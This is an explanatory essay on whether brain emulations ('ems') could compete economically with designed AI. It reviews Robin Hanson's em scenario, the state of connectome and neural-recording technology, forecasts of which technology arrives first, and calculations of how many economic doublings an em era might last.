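# Whether brain emulations could compete with designed AI

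## What emulations and designed AI are, and what it means to compete

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think, remember and work as that person would. Nobody has made one. Neuroscientists, philosophers and economists have discussed the idea for decades, usually under the name "whole brain emulation" or "uploading". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who calls emulations "ems", has worked out in the most detail what an economy staffed by them might look like. Designed AI could also do human work, but engineers build or train it from scratch without copying any brain. If both exist, and both run on computers that somebody has to pay for, employers can choose between them. The question is whether employers would keep choosing emulations, and for how long.

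### How an emulation would be made

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that would begin with recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, using implanted electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell fires. The next step, mapping the wiring, destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

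A connectome alone is far from enough to build an emulation that could do a job. It gives the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons) that join one cell to another. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it lacks the strength of each synapse, the delay in crossing it and the electrical properties of the cell. Modellers write equations in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and they have to fill in the missing numbers from activity recordings or by guesswork. The fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 uses identical settings for every neuron and scales all the connections by a single constant, found by trial and error. It still reproduced an act of feeding when the researchers stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain to get that result,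 and the model neither flies nor learns, as Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer*. An emulated worker would have to learn, so its model would also need rules for how connections strengthen, weaken and disappear with use. It would also need a virtual or robotic body through which to see and act.

A brain emulation could be built without understanding how the whole brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to porting software, which a programmer who knows the language can move to a new machine without knowing why it works. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) rely on the same idea and state the condition it requires, which they call scale separation. There must be some level of detail, perhaps the synapse or the concentrations of molecules inside the cell, below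 which events make no difference to what the brain does. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. Which details matter is still an open question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

A model can sound like a person without being an emulation of one. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a diary. It would pick up the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches the person's outputs without reproducing the internal causes behind them. An employer may not care about this difference, since a designed system that imitates a good accountant well enough competes for the accountant's job.

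Competing economically also requires less of an emulation than many people want from uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success, and the relevant one is "social role-fit", which means the emulation can do everything that some normal human job requires. Consciousness and being the same person as the original are separate levels. But it matters that the emulation copies a particular person, because most of the economic argument depends on copying people who are already very good at their work. Schons expects the first human-scale models to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. A generic brain would not have anyone's professional training.

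### What the makers of designed AI can choose

The makers of designed AI choose its architecture, training data and objective. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained. A model starts with random internal numbers and predicts the next word of a text. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, without using any measurements of a brain.

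The two kinds of mind also get their goals differently. In an interview, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told the journalist John Horgan that programmers can write a program's desires into it explicitly, whereas ems inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code that evolution gave humans". That contrast fits hand-written software better than today's trained models, whose developers shape goals indirectly and imperfectly through data and feedback. Those developers can still retrain a model or replace its architecture, but the people running Hanson's ems can make only a limited set of tweaks, because they do not understand the brain well enough to reorganise it.

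Human minds now run only in brains, so they don't compete with designed AI for hardware. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson treats the contents of a brain as another kind of code, which, once emulated, would have nearly equal access to artificial hardware and would compete with human-written code for the same roles.

### Hanson's scenario

The scenario goes back to Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*. It assumes that computers reach the power of a human brain well before anyone knows how to program human-level intelligence. The first software that can do a person's job would then be a ported brain, stored as a file that people can copy.

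Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer, whose copies need no childhood or law school. She may agree to make a copy, even with borrowed money, if its fees would pay for its hardware and leave it a life she considers worth living. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers fees, and she keeps copying until fees reach the lowest income she would accept. A few lawyers who reason this way are enough to lower fees across the profession to that level. There are then more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of one woman, and many of the earlier ones have lost their work. Hanson's theory included displacement by designed AI from the start. He wrote that the upload era would end with either human-level AI "at competitive hardware costs" or enough knowledge of the brain to modify minds substantially.

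*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) describes a society built on this mechanism. Once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available, almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities. Most emulations, or ems, are temporary copies that finish a short task and then end. The typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences a year in under nine hours. Hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to speed, so an hour of experienced work costs about the same at any speed, and the employer gains mainly by getting the result sooner.

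Today's economy doubles about once in fifteen years, and labour is one of the limits on its growth. In the em economy, factories make workers as fast as they make machines, and growth is faster than ever before. Hanson estimates that this economy doubles in less than a month, based partly on how long present-day factories take to make their own mass in machinery, which is one to three months, and partly on how growth sped up in the farming and industrial eras. Biological humans all have to retire, though as a group they grow rich on their investments. The era may last only one or two calendar years. Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that "something else" follows it, but he does not claim to know what.

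### What counts as competing

People mean different things when they argue over whether emulations (ems) would "stay competitive". Hanson's claim is about their share of world income. *Why Age of Em Will Happen* words it as terms for a bet: within the first D doublings of the economy after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period in which more than X per cent of world income pays for em work. Hanson considers his book's scenario still "pretty relevant" if X is 10, and gives an 80 per cent chance that it will prove a useful guide, where the book had given at least 5 per cent.

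A weaker claim is that an emulation can earn enough to cover its running costs. Let *w* be what one em earns in a year, *h* the yearly cost of the hardware, power and cooling that run it, *N* the number of working ems and *Y* world income. Hanson's claim requires *Nw*/*Y* to be large. The weaker claim requires only that *w* be at least *h*, which is possible whether there are a dozen ems or a trillion. But *h* depends on what the same computers could earn running something else, so better designed AI can raise *h* above *w* even if the em works as well as ever.

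An even weaker claim is that emulations would keep a few jobs where the buyer specifically wants an emulation. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson discussed a television episode in which fans can buy an emulation of a singer, who chats with them and helps with their hair and clothes. He thought the product was reasonable but the world around it was absurd, because emulations cheap enough for that job would be cheap enough for every other job too. That objection holds if emulations compete only with humans, but not once capable designed AI is on the market. The AI can do the accounts and the driving for less, while fans keep paying for the singer because they want her and not an imitation.

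Suppose that ten million fans each pay $100 a year for a copy of a singer, and that each copy costs $60 a year to run. Every copy covers its costs, so the job is safe. Together the copies earn $1 billion a year, which is 0.001 per cent of a $100 trillion world economy, or one ten-thousandth of Hanson's 10 per cent. If each copy cost $150 a year to run, the singer could keep her niche only with a subsidy, perhaps from a record label that valued the publicity.

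Staying in existence is different from competing. Hanson's retired ems no longer compete for work, but they may last a long time by slowing down until their savings cover the small amount of hardware they still use.

### Which comes first

Much depends on which technology arrives first, and arrival should be defined by price. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, and the researchers had largely extrapolated its wiring from a coarse MRI scan. Even a faithful emulation would not replace human workers if it ran that slowly and needed that much hardware. A useful threshold for the arrival of ems is therefore Hanson's, the point at which one costs no more than a median human worker. For designed AI, it is the point at which such systems can do nearly all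 paid work at a comparable hardware cost.

Hanson's books and essays assume that emulations come first. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he cares more about the order than the date. Emulations might take many centuries, he argues, and still arrive before human-level AI built by the usual methods. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI is less than halfway to human ability when emulations appear. In this case emulations start with the whole labour market, and the dispute is over how long they keep it. Arguments about how many times the economy would double in an emulation era, and how long a short era would feel to fast minds, apply to this case. So does the comparison with old software that stays in use, because only a system that people already depend on has the advantage of incumbency.

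If designed AI comes first, there may be no em era. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, on Slate Star Codex, gives a general reason to expect this order. Engineers have usually built a working technology before they understood the biology that does the same job. Cars do not run on artificial muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings. Current progress also suggests this order, since language models are already ahead of people at many cognitive tasks, while Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation is in the late 2040s. Emulations would then have to win work from designed AI, job by job. Their success would depend on low running costs, on comparative advantage (the principle that a worker who is worse at everything can still find something worth doing), on customers who trust a human mind more than a designed one, or on laws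 that reserve work for them.

The two might also arrive at about the same time, with neither entrenched. The outcome would then depend on whether people could improve emulations as readily as designed systems, and whether the world's work is varied enough to leave room for both. On the second point, Hanson told Klein that very different kinds of worker can each keep many jobs but close substitutes cannot, which is why ems would displace humans so thoroughly. By that rule, ems would keep more jobs if designed AI remained very unlike them. In 2016 Hanson was contrasting ems with traditional software, which is very unlike a person. Language models are a much closer substitute because they learn from human writing to do what human workers do. If emulations came first, the same two questions would arise as soon as designed AI caught up, and the answers would determine how the em era ended.

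## Whether emulations would arrive before designed AI

Hanson's case for emulations coming first compares two rates of progress. To estimate the rate for designed AI, he asked experienced AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had moved towards human ability in the past twenty years. He reports in *The Age of Em* that they typically said 5 to 10 per cent of the way, and that few had noticed progress speeding up. Extrapolating from these answers, he expected AI built by the usual methods to need another two to four centuries.

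Emulations looked closer than designed AI. Hanson told Horgan that emulations need cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. None is good enough yet, but he thought all three probably would be "within roughly a century". Computing and scanning have improved fairly steadily for decades, and extrapolating that progress is safer than guessing when a research field will have the ideas it lacks.

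Hanson also argues, independently of the survey answers, that redesigning a system from scratch makes less sense the more it has adapted in detail to its surroundings, as bacteria, cities, languages and legal codes have. He considers the human mind one of the most intricately adapted systems, and the world economy has in turn adapted to human minds. A new kind of mind that inherited all this detail at once should have a large advantage over one whose makers had to reinvent it.

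Hanson backed the argument with an even-odds bet against Joshua Fox. The bet will be settled when artificial minds of human level or above first control more computing power than biological humans do, counting human brains as computing power. Fox pays if emulations control most of the artificial share at that point, and Hanson pays otherwise. The stake is the value at that time of $3,000 invested in a stock index fund on the day of the bet.

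### How the forecast has fared

The AI half of the forecast has proved much too slow. At 5 to 10 per cent every twenty years, AI should have covered another 2.5 to 5 per cent of the distance since the book came out in 2016. In that time language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to doing work that employers pay experts to do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI can now often finish very large software tasks if the result is easy to check. Its author had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 and now expects faster. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem, though AI doesn't yet do chores such as unloading his dishwasher. Aaronson also says that the AI news of late 2026 would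 "absolutely" have looked like the start of runaway progress if sent back to 2006, twenty years being the interval in Hanson's question.

One problem with Hanson's question is that it treated subfields separately. That makes sense if each needs its own breakthroughs and human-level AI has to wait for the slow ones. Instead, developers found that one method, training large neural networks on more and more data, advanced translation, vision, programming and mathematics together. Researchers within any one of those subfields in 2005 had little reason to expect this.

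The argument from accumulated detail has held up better, though in a way that adds little to the case for emulations. Language models inherit a great deal from human minds, but they get it from text rather than brain scans. Hanson and Fox later agreed to judge their bet on a scale from a copy of the cell connections in one particular brain to the general algorithms in AI journals. A language model is close to the algorithms end, so it would count for Fox.

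Hanson's forecasts have moved, but not by much. In 2019 he still put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were the latest demonstrations, he gave a median of about 2150 and was "pretty sure" it would not happen in the next thirty years. Impressive demonstrations in 1983 had led him to leave graduate school to work on AI, and he concluded that such demonstrations appear every decade and mislead people each time. By then he thought emulations only "a bit more likely" than language-model AI to reach human level first. With emulations expected within a century and AI in 2150, the gap he expected between them had shrunk from centuries to a few decades.

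More recently, Hanson has worried that there will be too few innovators. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he expects world population to peak in about thirty years and then fall. Innovation would then stop, perhaps for centuries, unless cheap human-level AI arrives early enough to replace the missing people. He discussed this pause on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, followed by the prospect of full human-level AI within 60 to 90 years. He was still presenting the em scenario in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

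Other forecasters think Hanson is unlikely to be right about which will arrive first. He has a second bet, with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, on whether ems will come before "de novo AGI", meaning designed AI with human-level general ability. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus, and around autumn 2024 the 71 people who had answered gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning. They gave him a 1 per cent chance of winning another bet, that the GPT models would bring in under $1 billion from customers before 2025.

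That last bet bears on Hanson's best remaining defence, which is to judge the threat from AI by its share of income. Far more income goes to people than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI, and he thinks the time to worry is when AI's share gets high. People still earn most of the world's income, and AI cheap enough to replace nearly all of them has not arrived, so nothing has strictly refuted a date of 2150. But he expected AI's share to rise very slowly, and he misjudged how soon it would start to rise.

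### How far brain emulation has come

If designed AI is decades away rather than centuries, emulations must be even closer to arrive first. Of the technologies on Hanson's list, computing is the nearest to ready. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and that a large data centre could now run as many as a human brain has, though slowly and at great expense. Modellers still lack measurements to put into the equations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier.

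Wiring maps have improved the most. The first map, of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron by Schons's accounting. For a small animal such as the fruit fly, the cost is now around $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are bigger and more branched, and proofreading alone (people checking the software's tracing by eye) costs about $1,000 per neuron. For a whole-brain map to cost a billion dollars, the full cost per neuron has to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

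The mouse target now looks plausible. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole map could take 17 years. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Other groups swell the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, or give each neuron its own colour code so that software can tell neighbours apart. Schons now expects a first mouse map to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human map would still cost about $100 billion at today's prices.

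Recordings of living brains are much further behind. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal, even the worm, which has about 300. The best recordings capture half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes while it is held still, and under a third while it crawls, because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, too fast for any tracking software to follow. Optical methods can sample about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates that a mouse would need 14 billion readings a second and a human 17 trillion. According to the summary, data collection has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, recording would reach the mouse figure in about forty years and the human figure in more than eighty.

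A human emulation in the 2040s would therefore have to work without complete recordings. Researchers would need to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules, which they can measure in dead tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

Animal models show how much researchers can simulate with limited data. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal as of 2026 is BAAIWorm, which reproduces the basic movements of *C. elegans*. Its synapses never change, so it cannot learn, and it does not copy any individual worm. Shiu's fly model, which is based on the complete wiring of 140,000 neurons, has also reproduced an act of grooming. Mice have no complete wiring map, and researchers have modelled only regions of the mouse brain, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The most useful dataset may come from a zebrafish larva. Researchers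 at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 of its neurons as it performed tasks, then sliced and imaged the same brain, so that modellers can check wiring against activity in a single animal. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

From all this Schons draws a rough schedule. A good emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons might take three to eight years and something over $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse could follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. These are his optimistic figures, and he attaches wide error bars. Costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten more years, and the human 20 to 50 more, which stretches the range to the late 2090s. The human budget is also lower than today's price for the wiring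 map alone, so it already assumes that costs keep falling. Anders Sandberg's median for when the technology will be available is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

Even the late 2040s would be too early for an em that could take a job, since Schons's dates are for a generic brain, not a copy of a skilled worker. Calum Chace, who reviewed *The Age of Em*, expected a series of approximations before anyone made a faithful copy. Hanson agreed in *Chace on Age of Em* but thought the approximations would earn little. He pointed out that a person on recreational drugs is a very good emulation of a normal human but is worth much less on most jobs.

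More funding could bring brain emulation sooner, but little is coming. Basic neuroscience has received about half a billion dollars a year worldwide over the past two decades, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions a year. According to the summary, everyone working specifically on brain emulation would fit in one workshop room.

### Why learning rules are the main unknown

Hanson's remark about drugs is closer to the technical problem than he may have intended. A brain model has to cover two kinds of change. The faster kind is a neuron's response, within milliseconds, to the signals reaching it. The equations for this are decades old and match recordings fairly well, and the main open question is how much detail to include. The slower kind is learning, which most current models leave out. In learning, synapses change in strength over minutes and hours, and form or disappear over days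 and weeks.

A brain model that cannot learn might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but in the afternoon it could not remember a meeting from that morning. That may not matter to a scientist studying vision, but it would make an emulated lawyer useless.

Part of the difficulty is measurement. To find out how a synapse changes over a day, researchers would like to image it more than once. But the microscopes that show synapses sharply enough across a large volume need dead tissue, so researchers can image each synapse only once. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but a dish is a poor imitation of a brain, and rules that fit one may fail in the other. Synaptic changes also depend on gene activity, hormones, sleep and stress, which most current learning models don't include as inputs.

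Small errors in an emulation's learning rules could do a lot of damage. People who lose a large piece of brain to injury or surgery can often still think and talk, which suggests that moment-to-moment processing is robust. Learning looks more delicate. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and so does a night without sleep. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start out as a recognisable person and drift, over subjective weeks, into someone who behaves as if permanently medicated. Testers would find this hard to catch because it would show only after a long run.

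Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to work out the rules by which a brain's wiring changes. A million experiments on cultured neurons might cost around $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of scanning. A hundred million experiments might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Most of this would be a one-time expense, because people seem to differ far more in their wiring than in these rules.

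### How long emulation would take after human-level AI

If designed AI reaches human level first and then goes well past it, some of the obstacles to emulation disappear. Software could trace neurons without human proofreaders, and AI could plan the experiments and write the models. The remaining work is slow because it involves living cells and wet chemistry.

Work on the learning rules would probably determine how soon emulations could arrive. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before an experiment can start. One batch to derive the rules and another to check them would take three to six months, and three or four batches could take a year. AI might replace many of the experiments with molecular simulations, but someone would still have to check the simulations against real cells. Simulations also currently cost a thousand to ten thousand times as much per measurement as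 experiments.

A sensible team would next scan at least one mouse before scanning a person, because scanning destroys the brain and the team could not go back for an important molecule it had failed to record. It would run the mouse emulation, compare its behaviour with that of the living animal, and correct the method. One or two rounds of this might take two to four months. A cautious team would want to try monkeys as well.

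Scanning the human brain would take another two to four months and require an enormous facility. Imaging a whole brain with the tissue-swelling method would take about 16,000 microscope-years, even with faster optics than laboratories now use with that method. Finishing in one year would require 16,000 microscopes and one or two thousand laboratory workers, and finishing in three months would require four times as many of each. The chemical preparation would take at least several weeks, regardless of the amount of equipment.

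Most of these steps have to be done in order, because a mouse test means little until the learning rules have been worked out. Together they would take between seven and twenty months. The low end assumes that nearly everything works the first time and that someone has spent about $10 billion on equipment. A year or more is a fair guess. Spending heavily on the field beforehand might not save much of that time, because the AI could quickly redo most of the earlier thinking and the cells would still take just as long to grow.

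A superintelligent system might find a much faster way to scan a brain, but it would still have to extract petabytes of data from 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, at a resolution of about 15 nanometres. MRI scans of a living brain are thousands of times too coarse, and microscopes that come closer to that resolution can image only about a millimetre deep. Some proposals would put tiny machines inside the brain, but it is hard to say how quickly even a superintelligence could build them.

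### Whether emulations would ever matter economically

Some people conclude that emulations will never be an economic force if designed AI reaches human level first. The first emulations would be flawed and very expensive to run, and they would enter a market where designed AI already does the work and is still improving. An employer would always find that an emulation costs more and does less. Hanson's own account of growth makes the delay more damaging. He expects an economy with cheap human-level AI to double every few months, so after a lag of a year or two, emulations would enter a world economy several times larger and already organised around designed AI.

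Partial success at emulation could help designed AI arrive first. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that researchers might use what they learned about the brain to build brain-inspired AI before they completed an emulation.

The usual reply is that advanced AI could itself finish developing emulation technology. The estimates above make that quite plausible, so emulations would not necessarily have to wait until the end of the century. This makes it likely that emulations would exist, but it is a much weaker reason to think they would be worth hiring, because an AI able to work out the learning rules and run a brain-scanning factory could presumably also do accounting and legal drafting.

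The reply still has some merit. People might pay for emulation for reasons unrelated to the labour market, such as surviving their own deaths or testing psychiatric drugs without patients. If they did, an em's wages would not have to repay the billions spent on development. They would only have to cover its running costs, which is the weaker kind of competing. Advanced AI might also lower those costs.

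On Schons's dates, emulations would arrive first only if designed AI stalled, or governments halted it, for roughly twenty to seventy years. The stall would also have to spare the AI that brain emulation needs to trace neurons, and the steady staffing and funding it needs for laboratory work. The population decline that Hanson himself forecasts would stop neuroscience along with everything else, starting in about thirty years. On Schons's less optimistic dates, the first human emulation would still be unfinished then.

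## How many economic doublings an emulation era could last

Designed AI now looks likely to arrive before brain emulations (ems), but the argument over how long an em era could last assumes that emulations come first. Some of Hanson's readers accept this assumption but think the era would be too short to be worth considering, because designed AI would arrive a few hours later. Hanson answered them in *Researcher Returns Diminish*, an essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He measures the era in economic doublings, and its length depends on how much work on designed AI is left when cheap ems appear.

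### Hanson's calculation

Hanson forecasts that designed AI will take another two to four centuries at past rates of progress, and he uses the midpoint of 300 years. At today's rate of one doubling every 15 years, the world economy would double 20 times in that period. If ems arrive halfway through, 10 doublings remain, and an em economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months.

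Converting years to doublings assumes that AI progress keeps pace with economic growth. Hanson argues that economies now grow mainly through innovation, so output doubles only when abilities have doubled on average across all sectors. As long as AI research advances at the same rate relative to other kinds of innovation, each doubling of the economy brings the same amount of AI progress, whether the doubling takes 15 years or a month. Ems might be better than humans at inventing things, but if that speeds up all innovation equally, the era still lasts ten doublings and just takes less time.

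Written as a formula, the number of doublings left when ems arrive is

*D* = (*T* / 15) × (1 − *f*) × *g* / *s*

*T* is the number of years of AI progress left today at the past pace, and *f* is the fraction of that progress that researchers complete before ems arrive. *s* is the speed of AI research relative to other innovation, compared with the past. *g* is the number of times the economy doubles for each average doubling of ability. Hanson's basic case has *T* = 300, *f* = ½, and *s* = *g* = 1.

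Hanson's corrections change *s* and *g*. Researchers could inspect an em's brain circuits and experiment with variations, which might help designed AI in particular. He doubts that this would nearly double its relative speed, but even if *s* were 2, five doublings would remain. An em economy can also grow by making more ems without inventing anything. If half its growth comes that way, *g* is 2 and the ten doublings become twenty. He also expected computer hardware, on which AI research depends, to improve more slowly than in the past, which would lower *s* and lengthen the era. If *T* also varies between his limits of 200 and 400 years, the range widens to about 3 to 27 doublings.

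The correction from ten to twenty fits hand-written AI better than today's neural networks. Ems run on computers, so an economy that grows by making more ems is largely making more computers. Hand-written programs might gain little from that, but it would help developers of neural networks a lot, because they improve their models partly by training them with more computing power. Physical growth would then raise *s* as well as *g*, and the two effects might roughly cancel.

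Hanson also arrives at a short era by extrapolating from past trends in economic growth. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the economy to double every few months after the next great transition, and thinks that another transition might plausibly follow "within a year or two". At three months per doubling, that is four to eight doublings, near the low end of his other range.

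### Copies of the best researchers

None of this accounts for somebody deliberately setting a large number of ems to work on designed AI. A commenter on another Overcoming Bias post reasoned that Hanson's forecast of up to four centuries presumably assumed the field would stay about the size it was then, under 10,000 researchers, so the remaining work was at most 4 million researcher-years. Once em wages had fallen close to subsistence, the commenter argued, any government or large corporation could afford that much labour, and the resulting AI would be more efficient than ems and displace virtually all of them from the labour market.

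This is hard to dismiss on grounds of cost. Suppose a year of an em's work costs $50,000, which is far above an em's subsistence cost. Four million such years would cost $200 billion, and AI companies already spend hundreds of billions a year. At $1,000 per em-year, the total would be $4 billion. The project wouldn't need a huge staff either, since 4,000 ems running at 1,000 times human speed would do 4 million years of work in one calendar year.

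Hanson replied that researcher-years were the wrong measure, but he agreed that designed AI would follow ems within a year or two of clock time. This barely weakens his position, because a year or two at one doubling a month is 12 to 24 doublings, at least as many as in his basic case. He thinks it would feel like thousands of years to typical ems. The commenter then asked why researcher-years were the wrong measure if anyone could make many copies of the most productive researchers.

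*Researcher Returns Diminish* gives his reasons in reply to a more extreme version of the objection, in which somebody runs a million top researchers, each 100 times as good as an average one, at a million times human speed. Until now the field has had only about a thousand average researchers at any one time, so research would go a hundred billion times faster. Three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second, and somebody would pay for it to win the prize for reaching human-level AI first.

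### Hanson's four replies

Hanson first replies that an em running at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much as one at human speed, so the plan needs as much hardware as a trillion ordinary ems. The world has about 3.5 billion workers. If the em economy starts with that many human-speed ems and doubles monthly, it needs about eight doublings to reach a trillion. It needs about fifteen before a trillion is one per cent of the total, which is a more believable share for AI research. By then the em era would already have lasted as long as Hanson has in mind. But the commenter's project is far smaller. It takes four million researcher-years, about a thousandth of what 3.5 billion ems do in a year, so the cost objection barely applies to it.

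Ems could also speed up research on batteries, medicines or management. Hanson expects most fields to gain about as much as AI does, except where work has to wait for physical processes, and people facing only moderate delays could compensate by spending more. If economic growth follows the average of all fields, a simple calculation supports him. Suppose four-fifths of innovation speeds up a thousandfold and the rest not at all. The average still rises about 800-fold, so AI progress speeds up only 1.25 times as much as the economy, and ten economic doublings shrink to eight.

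But growth may depend more on the slowest fields than on the average. A better chip design is of little use until somebody builds the factory, and Hanson's estimate of monthly doublings rests partly on how fast factories can make their own mass in machinery. AI research is mostly software work, but it has physical limits too. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers two of them, the computing power needed to discover better algorithms and the time it takes to train each new system. An em that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the training run to finish. If these delays are mild enough for AI progress to speed up ten times as much as the rest of the economy, the em era shrinks from ten doublings to one.

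Hanson also thinks the objection overrates star researchers. Some people publish far more than others, but young copies of them assigned to a different field would not have published nearly as much. The output that could be expected of researchers beforehand varies much less than their actual output. He is probably right, although ems would make talent easier to identify. An employer could give copies of a thousand people the same problem many times and see who solves it reliably. The dispute makes little difference to the length of the era, because without the factor of 100 for talent, three centuries of work take ten seconds instead of a tenth of a second.

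Diminishing returns matter much more. Hanson argues that most useful innovation happens outside formal research and that advances in one field depend on advances in others. Doubling the number of researchers in a field will probably double its papers without doubling its useful progress. He says that where people have measured it, progress looks more like the square root of the number of researchers, so four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. He adds that if progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the world would be vastly underinvesting in research, and countries that spent more on it would grow much faster, but the data show at most a modest effect. This last point is weaker than it looks because countries can use one another's discoveries, so a country that pays for research may grow no faster than its neighbours even if the research is very productive.

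The square root changes the result a great deal. Suppose a million ems, running at 1,000 times human speed, take over the commenter's 400 years of work by 10,000 researchers. They supply 100,000 times the original effort. If progress were proportional to effort, they would finish in about a day and a half. With square-root returns, they would progress only about 316 times as fast as the original researchers and need about 1.3 years, enough time for 15 monthly doublings.

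Even with square-root returns, the million-times-speed version would still cut the em era short. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, so three centuries of work would take only about eight hours. Hanson's reply to that version has to be that nobody could afford the project until the era was well under way.

Cost and diminishing returns can be combined in one calculation. The table assumes that the em economy begins with 3.5 billion human-speed ems, that one in a hundred works on designed AI, and that the number of ems doubles every month. It shows how many times the economy doubles before they finish that work. The remaining work is given as the number of years 10,000 human researchers would need to complete it, and all the figures are illustrative.

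| Effect of ten times the research effort | Doublings if 400 years of work remain | Doublings if 10 years of work remain |
|---|---|---|
| Progress 10 times as fast (proportional) | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Progress about 3 times as fast (square root) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Progress twice as fast | 21 | 5.5 |

With 400 years of work left, square-root returns give ten doublings, the same as Hanson's basic case, although the calculation doesn't use his assumption that AI keeps pace with other innovation. The agreement is partly luck, because the square-root result depends on how fast the em economy doubles and Hanson's count doesn't. If the economy doubled only once a year, researchers would get more done during each doubling, and square-root returns would give about 3.5 doublings.

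### What AI companies are finding about returns

AI companies are adding large amounts of cheap machine labour to AI research, which gives some evidence of how far extra effort goes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. These figures show how much research labour AI can supply, but not how much that labour speeds up progress.

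METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI assistance was speeding up progress at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted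 most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

To compare this with Hanson's square root, we need to know how much extra labour it took to double the pace, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra treats the two as about equally important, so labour has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the figure by now may be around ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

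If ten times the labour only doubles the pace, returns are closer to the last row of the table than to the square root, and the em era would last longer than Hanson claimed. But the squaring comes from Cotra's choice of model, not from a measurement, and the staff's reports are a weak check on it.

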